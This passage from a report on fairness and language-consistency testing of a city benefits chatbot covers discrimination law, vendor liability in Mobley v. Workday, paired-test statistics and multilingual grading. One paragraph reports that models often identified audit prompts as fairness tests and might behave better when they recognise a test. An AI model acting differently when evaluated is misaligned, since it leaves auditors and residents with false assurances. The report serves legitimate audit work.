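American non-discrimination statutes generally list national origin but not language, so courts have to decide in each case whether treating a language unequally amounts to treating its speakers unequally. In Lau v. Nichols (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools had violated Title VI by giving no extra help to some 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry who spoke no English. That ruling relied on the effects of the schools' policy, but the Court later confined Title VI itself to intentional discrimination in Sandoval, a case about an English-only driving test.

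Other rulings have treated language as separate from origin. In Garcia v. Gloor (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the firing of a bilingual salesman who broke his employer's English-only rule, reasoning that he could easily have complied. Soberal-Perez v. Heckler (1983) is closer to the benefits chatbot. Spanish speakers challenged Social Security's English-only notices, and another appeals court rejected their claim because language alone does not identify a protected group.

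Federal policy has also weakened. In March 2025, when President Trump made English the official language, he revoked a 2000 executive order that told agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. Some narrower duties remain in statutes. The law governing federal food assistance, for example, requires states to use bilingual staff and printed material in areas where many low-income households speak another language. That provision predates chatbots and does not set a standard for how complete a Spanish answer must be.

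European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's equality directives don't list language as a protected ground, though its Charter of Fundamental Rights does, and the Charter binds member states when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has named language as one of several markers of ethnic origin, but has held that a single marker is not enough to establish it. In UK equality law, race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins, so a worse service in Polish could be indirect discrimination unless the provider can justify it. Cost alone would be a weak justification, although a small office with few Polish-speaking clients might combine it with other reasons.

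Wales has something closer to a consistency guarantee. Under a 2011 law, public bodies must meet standards based on the principle of treating Welsh no less favorably than English. The standards protect the language itself, so a resident who speaks both can still insist on Welsh. They don't cover other languages, such as Polish.

If the benefits chatbot left details out of its Spanish answers, as the chatbots in the voting study did, a Spanish speaker in most American cities would struggle to base a discrimination claim on the omission. A contractual promise about language therefore adds more to existing law than one about gender or race.

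### Whether the vendor is liable

The leading American case on an AI supplier's liability is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. In 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

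In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, and the employers had allegedly handed part of their traditional role, rejecting candidates, to Workday. She distinguished this from the case of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker supplies only a tool, so the employer alone would be responsible.

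Chang argues that whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much weight its software has in the decision. A vendor whose recommendations recruiters almost never override would be an agent, even if the recruiters are formally free to disagree. A company that only publishes a model for others to run would not, because no employer has delegated anything to it. This is an argument about what courts should hold, and no appeals court has yet endorsed it in this case.

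On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin went further under California law. She held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination even if its customer is not, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies, such as signs of medical leave. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not allow them to, according to HR Dive.

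The court must now decide whether applicants can sue together. The plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action on September 14, 2026, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. She had provisionally allowed that group to sue together in 2025. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

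Workday's latest arguments show how hard such a case is to prove. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A claimant needs records of which features were running, and usually neither she nor the public has them.

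Even a final victory for Mobley would not make the benefits chatbot's reseller liable to residents, because the "agent" wording comes from employment law and Title VI applies to recipients of federal money. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a public body remains responsible for a service it provides through a contractor. Residents will therefore usually sue the city, which needs its contract to recover the cost. Chang observes that Workday and its customers already divide such risks through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses. An indemnity tied to a consistency guarantee would give the city a contractual right to recover its losses before any court has settled who is liable.

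### Where the legal duty and invariance diverge

A system can ignore identity and still break the law. Suppose the chatbot tells residents of three ZIP codes to bring original documents to the welfare office, because past claims from those areas contained more errors. Changing a resident's name never changes the answer, so a paired test by race shows a flip rate of zero. But if 60 percent of the city's Black residents and only 15 percent of its white residents live in those areas, Black residents are four times as likely to have to go to the office.

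The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar practice in CHEZ (2015). An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had hung its meters six or seven meters up in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at normal height elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The court held that the practice could be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because of ethnic origin, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. It also allowed the claim of a local shopkeeper who was not Roma. A court would ask the same questions about the benefits chatbot's ZIP code rule, including whether the city could have checked documents online for everyone.

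In the United States, the outcome would depend on the state. Illinois expressly forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, and its 2003 act would let a resident challenge the city's rule based on its effects. Elsewhere, she might have to prove that the city chose the ZIP codes because of race. The city could catch this problem by altering the ZIP code in its tests. It could not do the same for every proxy, since the supplier may not know which details the model relies on. To catch the others, the city needs figures on how real residents of different groups fare.

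The law also permits many differences that a simple invariance test would count as failures. A chatbot that tells a 67-year-old but not a 27-year-old about a program for the elderly is applying an age limit the legislature set. The federal Age Discrimination Act makes an exception for benefits that a law grants on the basis of age. A contract has to make the same exception, as the city's specification does in its permitted differences.

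In other respects the contract is stricter than the law. A chatbot that gives better answers to polished sentences than to clumsy ones breaches a guarantee about wording, but an affected resident has a legal claim only if she can connect the difference to a characteristic such as national origin or disability. Similarly, if changing a person's gender flips some decisions in favor of men and others in favor of women, and the flips cancel out, men and women do equally well overall, which leaves little basis for a disparate impact claim.

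That changes if the losses for women all concern one benefit. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not defend a discriminatory exam by showing that later stages of selection made the overall result fair. The ruling concerns employment, but it supports the city's separate limit for each program.

Disability law can make it unlawful to give everyone the same answer, for instance when a blind resident asks where to apply and gets a map. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires a city to communicate effectively with disabled people and to make reasonable modifications to its practices. The UK's Equality Act requires reasonable adjustments, and service providers must anticipate the need for them. A paired test that adds "I am blind" to the question should therefore count an unchanged answer as a failure.

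The duty has limits, which help with drafting. In Alexander v. Choate (1985), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's decision to cut Medicaid hospital coverage to 14 days a year. Among hospital patients, 27.4 percent of disabled people needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8 percent of others. The Court found that disabled patients still had meaningful access to the same benefit. The ruling is consistent with the city's exception for disability, which changes the form of help but not the list of programs.

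### What a passed test would prove in court

Suppose a resident claims that the chatbot told her she did not qualify because she is a woman, and the city shows that the chatbot passed a gender test. The result is useful evidence against disparate treatment, particularly if the test used the same model version and system prompt and included cases near the income limit, but it is not conclusive. An average gap of 1 point is within the contract's limit of 2, but the law has no such allowance for treating an individual worse because of her sex. An expert could produce better evidence by rerunning her own conversation many times with only the gender changed.

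The same result would do little to rebut a claim of disparate impact. The test keeps income, household and address the same in both versions, whereas the claim concerns what happens when those facts differ between groups. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, seems to overlook this in its standard for AI financial products. It calls for testing with invented customers who have identical finances to identify disparate impact, but such a test mainly detects disparate treatment.

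A failed bias test can also hurt the company that ran it. Consumer Reports warns that a company that finds a proxy for a protected group and leaves it in place has documented that it knew about the proxy, which strengthens a claim of intentional discrimination. Companies may respond by running tests through their lawyers. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case ruled that the company could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's attorneys had curated the data to give legal advice. Workday could tell the public that it tests for bias without losing the right to withhold the data.

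A test that a procurement contract requires has an obvious business purpose, so a supplier would find it much harder to keep the results from a court. That makes contractual testing more valuable to residents but less attractive to suppliers. California's employment regulations add an incentive to test, because they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defense, along with the test's quality, its scope, how recent it was and what the company did about the results. Under that standard, a pass from a model version that the developer has since replaced would probably count for little.

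## Testing whether a person's identity changes the answer

The city can enforce a limit on differences between groups only if it can show that identity, rather than chance, changed the chatbot's answers. The usual method is the paired test, which social scientists used on people long before anyone applied it to software. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name such as Emily or Greg, or Lakisha or Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more calls from employers.

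A manager who received the same résumé twice under two names would become suspicious, so the economists had to compare averages across many employers. A tester can send a chatbot the same case hundreds of times, starting a new conversation each time. But the chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the test has to measure that variation as well.

### The paired test, step by step

For the benefits chatbot, a paired test could run as follows:

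1. Choose the cases. The city's specification already provides 1,000. Many cases are worth more than many runs of a few cases, because a hundred runs of one case provide information only about that case.
2. Choose the identity cues. The tester uses several names for each group and at least one other kind of cue, such as a direct statement of gender.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the system prompt, the model version and the documents that the chatbot can search. Some models accept a seed, a number that is meant to make their random choices repeatable. If the chatbot's model does, both versions of a case get the same seed.
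4. Run each version several times.
5. Calculate the noise floor from the repeated runs of each version.
6. Compare the groups. The tester averages the runs within each case, subtracts one group's result from the other's, and then averages these differences over all the cases.
7. Correct for the number of comparisons.

The last step matters because a long list of comparisons will produce some false alarms. If a tester reports every difference that had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, 1,000 comparisons will yield about 50 false alarms even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. The city's specification covers ten programs and four kinds of recorded behavior, so gender alone involves at least 40 comparisons. One common remedy, Holm's method, limits the probability of even one false alarm in a set of comparisons. Another, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, is less strict and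 limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

### How often a model changes its own answer

*Instability Floors* reports noise floors for clinical AI from 16 invented patient cases, each run ten times without changes. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 8.7 percent of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for urging caution about a controlled substance. The instructions contained no criteria for the controlled-substance decision, so the model may have varied partly because the question was vague. If so, the city might lower its chatbot's noise floor by writing clearer eligibility instructions.

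Across six models the noise floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither the vendor nor the size of the model predicted it, so the city cannot use a figure from someone else's test. It also cannot remove the noise entirely. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero stopped the variation in three of four models on the researchers' own computer. With a model on a commercial host, about 2 percent of decisions still changed. One likely reason is that the host processes many customers' requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39 percent of the main model's noise, but a test done this way would match the city's service only if residents also got the majority answer.

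The noise floor also determines how to read a flip rate. Let p be the probability that a resident hears yes in one version of a case, and q the probability in the other. Two runs of the first version will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). *Instability Floors* shows that

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

Suppose the chatbot, in a borderline case, says yes to a man 55 percent of the time and to a woman 45 percent of the time. Two identical requests will get different answers 49.5 percent of the time, and two requests that differ only in gender will get different answers 50.5 percent of the time. The ten-point disadvantage adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is poor evidence of equal treatment.

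This exposes a weakness in the city's specification, which allows a flip rate up to 3 points above the noise floor. That limit alone would permit a shift of about 17 points in every case. The separate 2-point limit on the average gap would rule out such a shift if it always disadvantaged women. But if women lost 17 points in half of a program's cases and gained 17 in the other half, the chatbot would meet both limits. To find such a pattern, the tester has to run individual cases many times, or at least report results separately for different kinds of household.

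A tester can check whether a model consistently favors one gender by counting the flips in each direction. If gender has no effect, a flip is equally likely to favor men or women. In the income test by Pan and colleagues, 348 flips favored men and 319 favored women. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven roughly a quarter of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the model favored men.

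### An audit of pain treatment

American doctors have long given Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than white patients, and a model that learned from medical writing could do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each combining one model with one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many that anyone can download.

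Each model read short cases and rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10. It also decided whether to give an opioid and, in most cases, whether the dose should be low or high. The patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some versions stated both, while others signaled race through a name. Young and Matthews compared every patient with a white man in the same case. They wrote six cases with the help of a language model and took 50 more from a set that a clinician had written.

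A badly designed test case can hide bias. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated that number in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. Young and Matthews then removed the rating. The city's test cases should likewise leave out any statement by the resident that she qualifies.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger panel remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. For pain ratings, the data also ruled out any gap between groups larger than one point on the ten-point scale. On the clinician's cases, the data ruled out a gap larger than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons.

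The results for opioids are much less precise. In a first study of four models on six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the clinician's 50 cases, they could show that most differences in how often a model offered an opioid were within 10 points, but could show that only 170 of 238 were within 5 points. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered these cases also offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, which left almost no room to offer one more often to anyone else.

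Six differences did remain significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all of them favored Black patients. The largest opioid difference was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on, which offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. This could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. If it is real, it would breach a contract like the city's, which limits gaps in either direction.

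Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients. The white man got the high dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another. Even two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 12B, differed by about 25 percentage points. One was a compressed copy run on the researchers' own computer, and the other was a fuller copy run by a commercial host. The two also ran on different software, so compression may not be the cause.

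### What a buyer may conclude

A hospital that plans to use one of these configurations for a similar task has good evidence that a patient's name or stated race or sex will not noticeably change the pain rating, but it does not have comparable evidence about opioid offers. If its contract allowed a gap of only 2 points in opioid offers, this audit would be far too small to show that a model complied.

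The result also doesn't carry over to a different setup. Young and Matthews used one wording, required short answers in a fixed format, and gave the models no system prompt. The three proprietary models were small ones from 2025. A real service may also look up documents, and changing the person's identity could affect which ones it finds. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* reports that medical systems with document search were substantially more sensitive to patients' demographics than models alone. The city would therefore need to test the reseller's finished chatbot, with its instructions and its library of benefit rules, rather than accept the developer's results for the underlying model.

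The audit also shows that a model can treat groups equally and still perform poorly. In the first study, Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient in a case the same pain rating, regardless of race or sex. On the clinician's cases, it matched the reference answer only 5 percent of the time, mostly because it chose the high dose. The reference answer is a crude standard of care, since it was the low dose in all 50 cases, but a hospital would want to know about this result before buying the model for its consistency. The choice of configuration probably deserves at least as much attention from buyers as the gaps between groups.

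### Why the choice of cue matters

Young and Matthews found that one model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. The difference came almost entirely from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker, while the other, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like everyone else's. The difference may therefore reflect the name rather than the group. With only one name for white men, Young and Matthews could not have distinguished between these explanations.

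Results differ much more between kinds of cue than between names. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. None of the correct answers depended on race or gender. The researchers signaled that a user was Black in four ways: a typical first name, an explicit label, a question in African American English, or earlier conversations with a Black user.

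The type of cue used to signal a user's race affected the answers more than the race itself. With the same type of cue, the changes in the answers for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 (1 is a perfect correlation), compared with about 0.66 for one racial group across different types of cue. For both race and gender, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group the model favored in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. A test with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

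A model can miss some cues to a user's identity. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99 percent of the time from an explicit label, but only 9 to 36 percent of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. It almost never identified them from earlier conversations. A model can therefore pass a test that uses names because it rarely infers the identity they were meant to signal.

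Identity cues also carry other information. A dialect, for example, changes the grammar of the question. One small model, OLMo 2, never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to the writing style.

A supplier can honestly promise that a listed set of names or a listed dialect will not change the answer by more than a stated amount, but it cannot promise the same for "race". The city should choose cues that its chatbot will actually encounter and report the results for each one separately. If residents use the chatbot anonymously, dialect and details of family life are more realistic cues than names.

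### Rating, ranking and recognizable tests

The form of the question can also affect the result. In an experiment on charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked several requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and signaled race and gender only through names.

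Vohra and Ravikiran fixed 36 comparisons in advance, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points on a scale of 1 to 5, about half the advantage in the charity experiment. They could also rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the largest one Lukk reported, but not in lending or medicine, where the data were too noisy.

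A ranking test can seem to show fairness even when it fails. When the applicants' files differed only in names that signaled different races, the models ranked all the applicants equal every time. They did the same when the files differed only in a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. When asked later what the request was for, the models described such comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89 percent of the time. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, but this experiment could not show whether that happened.

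To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the applicants different qualifications and balanced them so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every place on the list. Only 2 percent of the models' responses then included an unprompted remark that the request was a fairness test. In these rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. The city's chatbot advises one resident at a time and has no applicants to rank, but a service that sets priorities for housing would need to rotate the order in which applicants are listed.

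Evaluators who find no disparity should also show that their test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their data and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Sample size also affects what a test can detect. Morla and colleagues detected a small difference between groups that the same test had missed with half as much data.

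### Why other studies find disparities

Other recent tests have found clear differences. *FairMedQA* (2025) reports biases by race, sex and socioeconomic status in 12 models that answered medical questions. Accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points, according to Young and Matthews's summary. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's gender altered 9.9 to 43.8 percent of decisions, depending on the model. These rates are alarming, but determining how much gender contributed requires comparing them with a noise floor.

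The evidence on dialect is more consistent. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports negative associations with speakers of African American English in nine of ten models when the speaker was a potential neighbor, and in all ten when the speaker was a potential roommate. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that had the same meaning. Three models rated every tweet for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

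All three models rated the standard English versions as more articulate, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a medium effect by statistical convention. The gaps generally grew when a model saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect increased by about half. This seems to conflict with the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, but their applicants' files differed only in name, which gave a model almost nothing to compare, while the tweets differed visibly in dialect.

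The tests also measured different things. Calling a tweet inarticulate is a judgment about style, whereas an applicant's eligibility for a housing grant depends largely on her income. A model could contain a stereotype about dialect that doesn't affect such a decision. Still, Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect changed practical advice. For OLMo 2, it shifted the average answer by 4 to 8 percent, though not always in the same direction.

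These results make it quite plausible that a current model will pass a test that varies names on a task with clear rules and still respond unequally to dialect, especially on tasks that involve judging people. They don't support a general conclusion that models are biased or fair. For the benefits chatbot, dialect deserves a separate test that records whether the answer is yes and how complete and courteous it is.

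A fix may also work for only one form of the test. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for others. The improvements did not hold reliably when the model compared tweets side by side. A supplier that fixes its system after failing a test should therefore have to pass a different test, with new cases and in a form that matches how residents use the system.

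### When identity emerges in conversation

Most paired tests put the identity cue and the question into a single message, but real users often reveal who they are gradually. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) that testers have focused on how models judge other people, such as job applicants, and neglected how they treat the user. They distinguish between signals a model can infer from a name or a place, signals in the user's writing style, and facts the user states. An assistant that remembers past conversations can accumulate all of these, so a one-message test measures only how it responds when they first appear.

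They also recommend measuring more than the decision. A chatbot might give two people the same advice about asking for a raise but phrase it confidently for one and tentatively for the other. They tested Chilean first and last names with three models on nine kinds of task. Vocabulary, tone and content varied systematically with the name, most consistently on questions about employment. For the city, a checklist of required facts is probably the most useful of these measures, since an answer that omits a deadline harms a resident more than one with a cautious tone.

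Tonneau and colleagues placed earlier conversations before a fixed question, as Kearney and colleagues had done, and found that conversation history gave a different result from the majority of cues in five of the nine combinations of model and task. It is hard to tell what the model responded to, because people in different groups discuss different things. One conversation in the test opened with a question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, so a model that reacted to it might have been responding to the car rather than the person's identity.

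The city could reduce this problem by asking volunteers from different groups to describe the same invented household to the chatbot in their own words. The tester would then replay each recorded conversation and end it with the same question, restating all the facts. Replaying keeps the versions comparable but misses any differences that would build up through the chatbot's own replies. A few live conversations could check for those differences, but they would be harder to compare, so they seem better suited to finding problems than to proving a breach of contract.

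### Changing the model's internal representation

Another kind of test alters the model's internal calculations instead of the text. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used such directions in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* to test for bias in simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medicine.

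Suppose h is the model's representation of a loan application and v is the direction for gender. The tester first removes whatever gender signal h already contains, which gives a neutral version h₀. She then adds a chosen amount of the signal back:

h′ = h₀ + λv

λ runs from −1, the most masculine setting, to 1, the most feminine. The tester records the model's decision at each setting and fits a straight line to the results. The steeper the line, the more the decision depends on the model's representation of gender, even if the application never mentions gender.

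For Llama 3.1 8B, stating whether a loan applicant was a man or a woman changed the predicted probability of bad credit by 0.7 percentage points. The internal test gave a slope of about 5 points, with more favorable predictions for women. Cyberey and colleagues then ran an ordinary test using names that belong almost exclusively to one sex, and the gap rose to 4.3 points. This suggests that the internal test had detected a real dependence that stating the applicant's gender did not reveal. Both methods found little bias in admissions and medicine, so the internal test does not produce a positive result everywhere.

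The method's measurements can still depend heavily on how the researchers find the direction. In a simulated trial, the legal model Saul-7B had a slope of about 20 points toward convicting defendants when the researchers derived the direction for race from examples of dialect. The slope was less than 5 points when they derived it from texts about racial identity. The method also assumes that a single straight direction can represent race or gender, which is a considerable simplification.

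The tester needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies like Anthropic and OpenAI do not generally give their customers. The city could run this test on a model that anyone can download, or ask the developer of a closed model to run it and disclose the result. Residents cannot send the chatbot an altered internal representation, so a steep line does not prove that anyone got a worse answer, but the city can use it to identify which groups and programs need more paired cases.

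## Testing whether the language changes the answer

Testers can check for gender differences by changing only a name or a sentence, but to check for language differences they have to translate the whole message. If the Spanish answer is worse than the English one, the cause may be the chatbot, the translation of the question, or the person or program that scored the answers. The city has to separate these causes before it can hold the supplier responsible. It also needs the contract more for language than for gender, because discrimination law rarely protects language as such.

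### What can stay the same across languages

A resident's income and household are the same in any language, so the chatbot should reach the same conclusion about her eligibility and cite the same rule. It should also give the same deadline, list of required documents and way to apply, and make mistakes no more often in one language than in another. If it refuses to help an English speaker forge a pay slip, it should refuse a Spanish speaker too.

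A test across languages can't keep the wording the same, because a word-for-word translation often reads badly and can mislead. De la Fuente and colleagues found Spanish answers about voting that confused polling places with county election offices. Politeness also varies between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that government AI institutes ran jointly in ten languages. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a direct no, which would seem impolite in those cultures. A tester who counted refusals by searching for the equivalent of "I cannot" would miss many of them.

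Local law can also change the correct answer. The same exercise included a request meant to test respect for copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. The city needs no such exception because its Spanish and English speakers live under the same benefit rules, but a supplier that sells one chatbot in several countries does need one.

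Consistency and accuracy need separate measurements, just as the gender test needs both a flip rate and an average gap. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model must be consistent, so a rise in consistency may only reflect a rise in accuracy. The paper therefore sorts each pair of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct. If a chatbot is right 92 percent of the time in English and 90 percent in Spanish, it could be right in only one language in anywhere from 2 to 18 percent of cases.

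### Translating and writing the cases

The translator has to know the benefit system as well as the language. U.S. Digital Response, which has worked on New Jersey's unemployment insurance, reports that the state's approved translation vendors didn't know the program's vocabulary or account for the state's different Spanish dialects. Machine translation can be worse for less common languages. When the Canadian team in the joint test translated questions into Cantonese by machine, the output often slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy editing.

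After a professional has translated the city's cases into Spanish, a second translator who has not seen the originals should translate them back into English. If "household" comes back as "family", the Spanish version may have changed whose income counts. This check catches changes of meaning but not stiff wording, because a literal Spanish sentence can come back as natural English, so a native speaker also has to read the Spanish on its own.

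Even a well-translated test set is limited if an English speaker chose the cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that translated tests can miss problems that have no English counterpart. For example, Spanish-speaking caseworkers might ask about money that a resident sends to relatives abroad, which an English-speaking colleague might never think of. Spanish-speaking caseworkers should write part of the test set, and a translator should put those cases into English. The tester can then compare the answers in both languages on every case and see whether the gap between them depends on which language the case was first written in.

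### Checking the graders in each language

Bilingual caseworkers are expensive, so testers often use another language model to score the answers. NAAIMES, the network of institutes behind the joint test, covers nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and to use the same criteria and graders throughout a comparison.

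The grader also needs to be validated in languages other than English. Vij and colleagues found that their AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. AI graders tend to be too lenient, for example when an answer opens with a warning and then gives harmful advice.

A grader that is more lenient in one language can hide almost any gap. Its score for a language is

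measured accuracy = A × s + (1 − A) × f

where A is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose the chatbot is right 92 percent of the time in English and 78 percent in Haitian Creole, and the grader accepts 98 percent of correct answers in both. If it also accepts 10 percent of wrong answers in English but 60 percent in Creole, the scores come out at 91.0 and 89.6 percent. A real gap of 14 points has shrunk to just over 1.

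Newer graders may be more reliable. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety judgments with those of 18 bilingual reviewers on 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages, and found an average kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found 0.80 to 0.83 with GPT-5.2, although on different languages and with simpler categories. The city still has to run its own check, because judging whether a benefits answer is complete differs from judging whether an answer is safe.

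A bilingual caseworker should then look at every case in which the two languages got different scores, without knowing which cases the supplier disputes.

| What the caseworker finds | Cause | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The two questions do not mean the same thing | Translation | Corrects the question and runs both versions again |
| The two answers are equally good | Grader | Corrects the score and rechecks the grader in that language |
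| One answer omits or misstates something | Chatbot | Counts the failure against the supplier |

She should also review a sample of cases with equal scores, since a lenient grader would hide failures there. Most differences will probably be real. In the joint test, over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and another language came from differences in the answers' content, not from subjective scoring. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how much harder particular questions became in another language. But a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme results, so those are worth finding and repairing.

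### Accuracy and completeness in recent models

The voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues is the closest match to the benefits chatbot. In that study, the gap between English and Spanish varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 14 points, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61 to 38 percent. Even GPT-5.5's 7-point gap would have failed a 3-point limit, although newer models may do better. To check the scoring, analysts reread 300 answers side by side, all to the questions with the widest differences.

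The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so they did not omit information because they were shorter. They may have omitted it partly because the model did not search. Answers that cited no source, probably because the model had not looked anything up, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. The city can check for this by recording whether its chatbot retrieves the same benefit rule for the English and Spanish versions of a case. Translating the rules might not be enough. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave models the same articles and questions in 18 languages, and answer quality fell further in languages with few digital resources than in Portuguese.

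Tests of simple facts also show inconsistency across languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) asked eight models to judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Of the claims they judged correctly in English, they got 15.7 percent wrong in another language. An analysis of the models' internal representations suggests that slightly more than half of the overall gap came from information missing in the other language, and the rest from information the model had but did not use in its verdict. A correction aimed at the second cause reduced the 15.7 percent figure to 12.3 percent.

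*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate, though several of them still varied noticeably between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled four openly available models repeatedly and still found their answers systematically unstable across languages, so the variation is not only due to chance in single runs.

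A supplier could train its model to be more consistent, but the city should be careful about how the supplier proves the improvement. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts et al., 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The largest gain in consistency did not carry over to answers the model wrote freely. Residents read free text, so a multiple-choice test would not show that the answers they receive had become more consistent.

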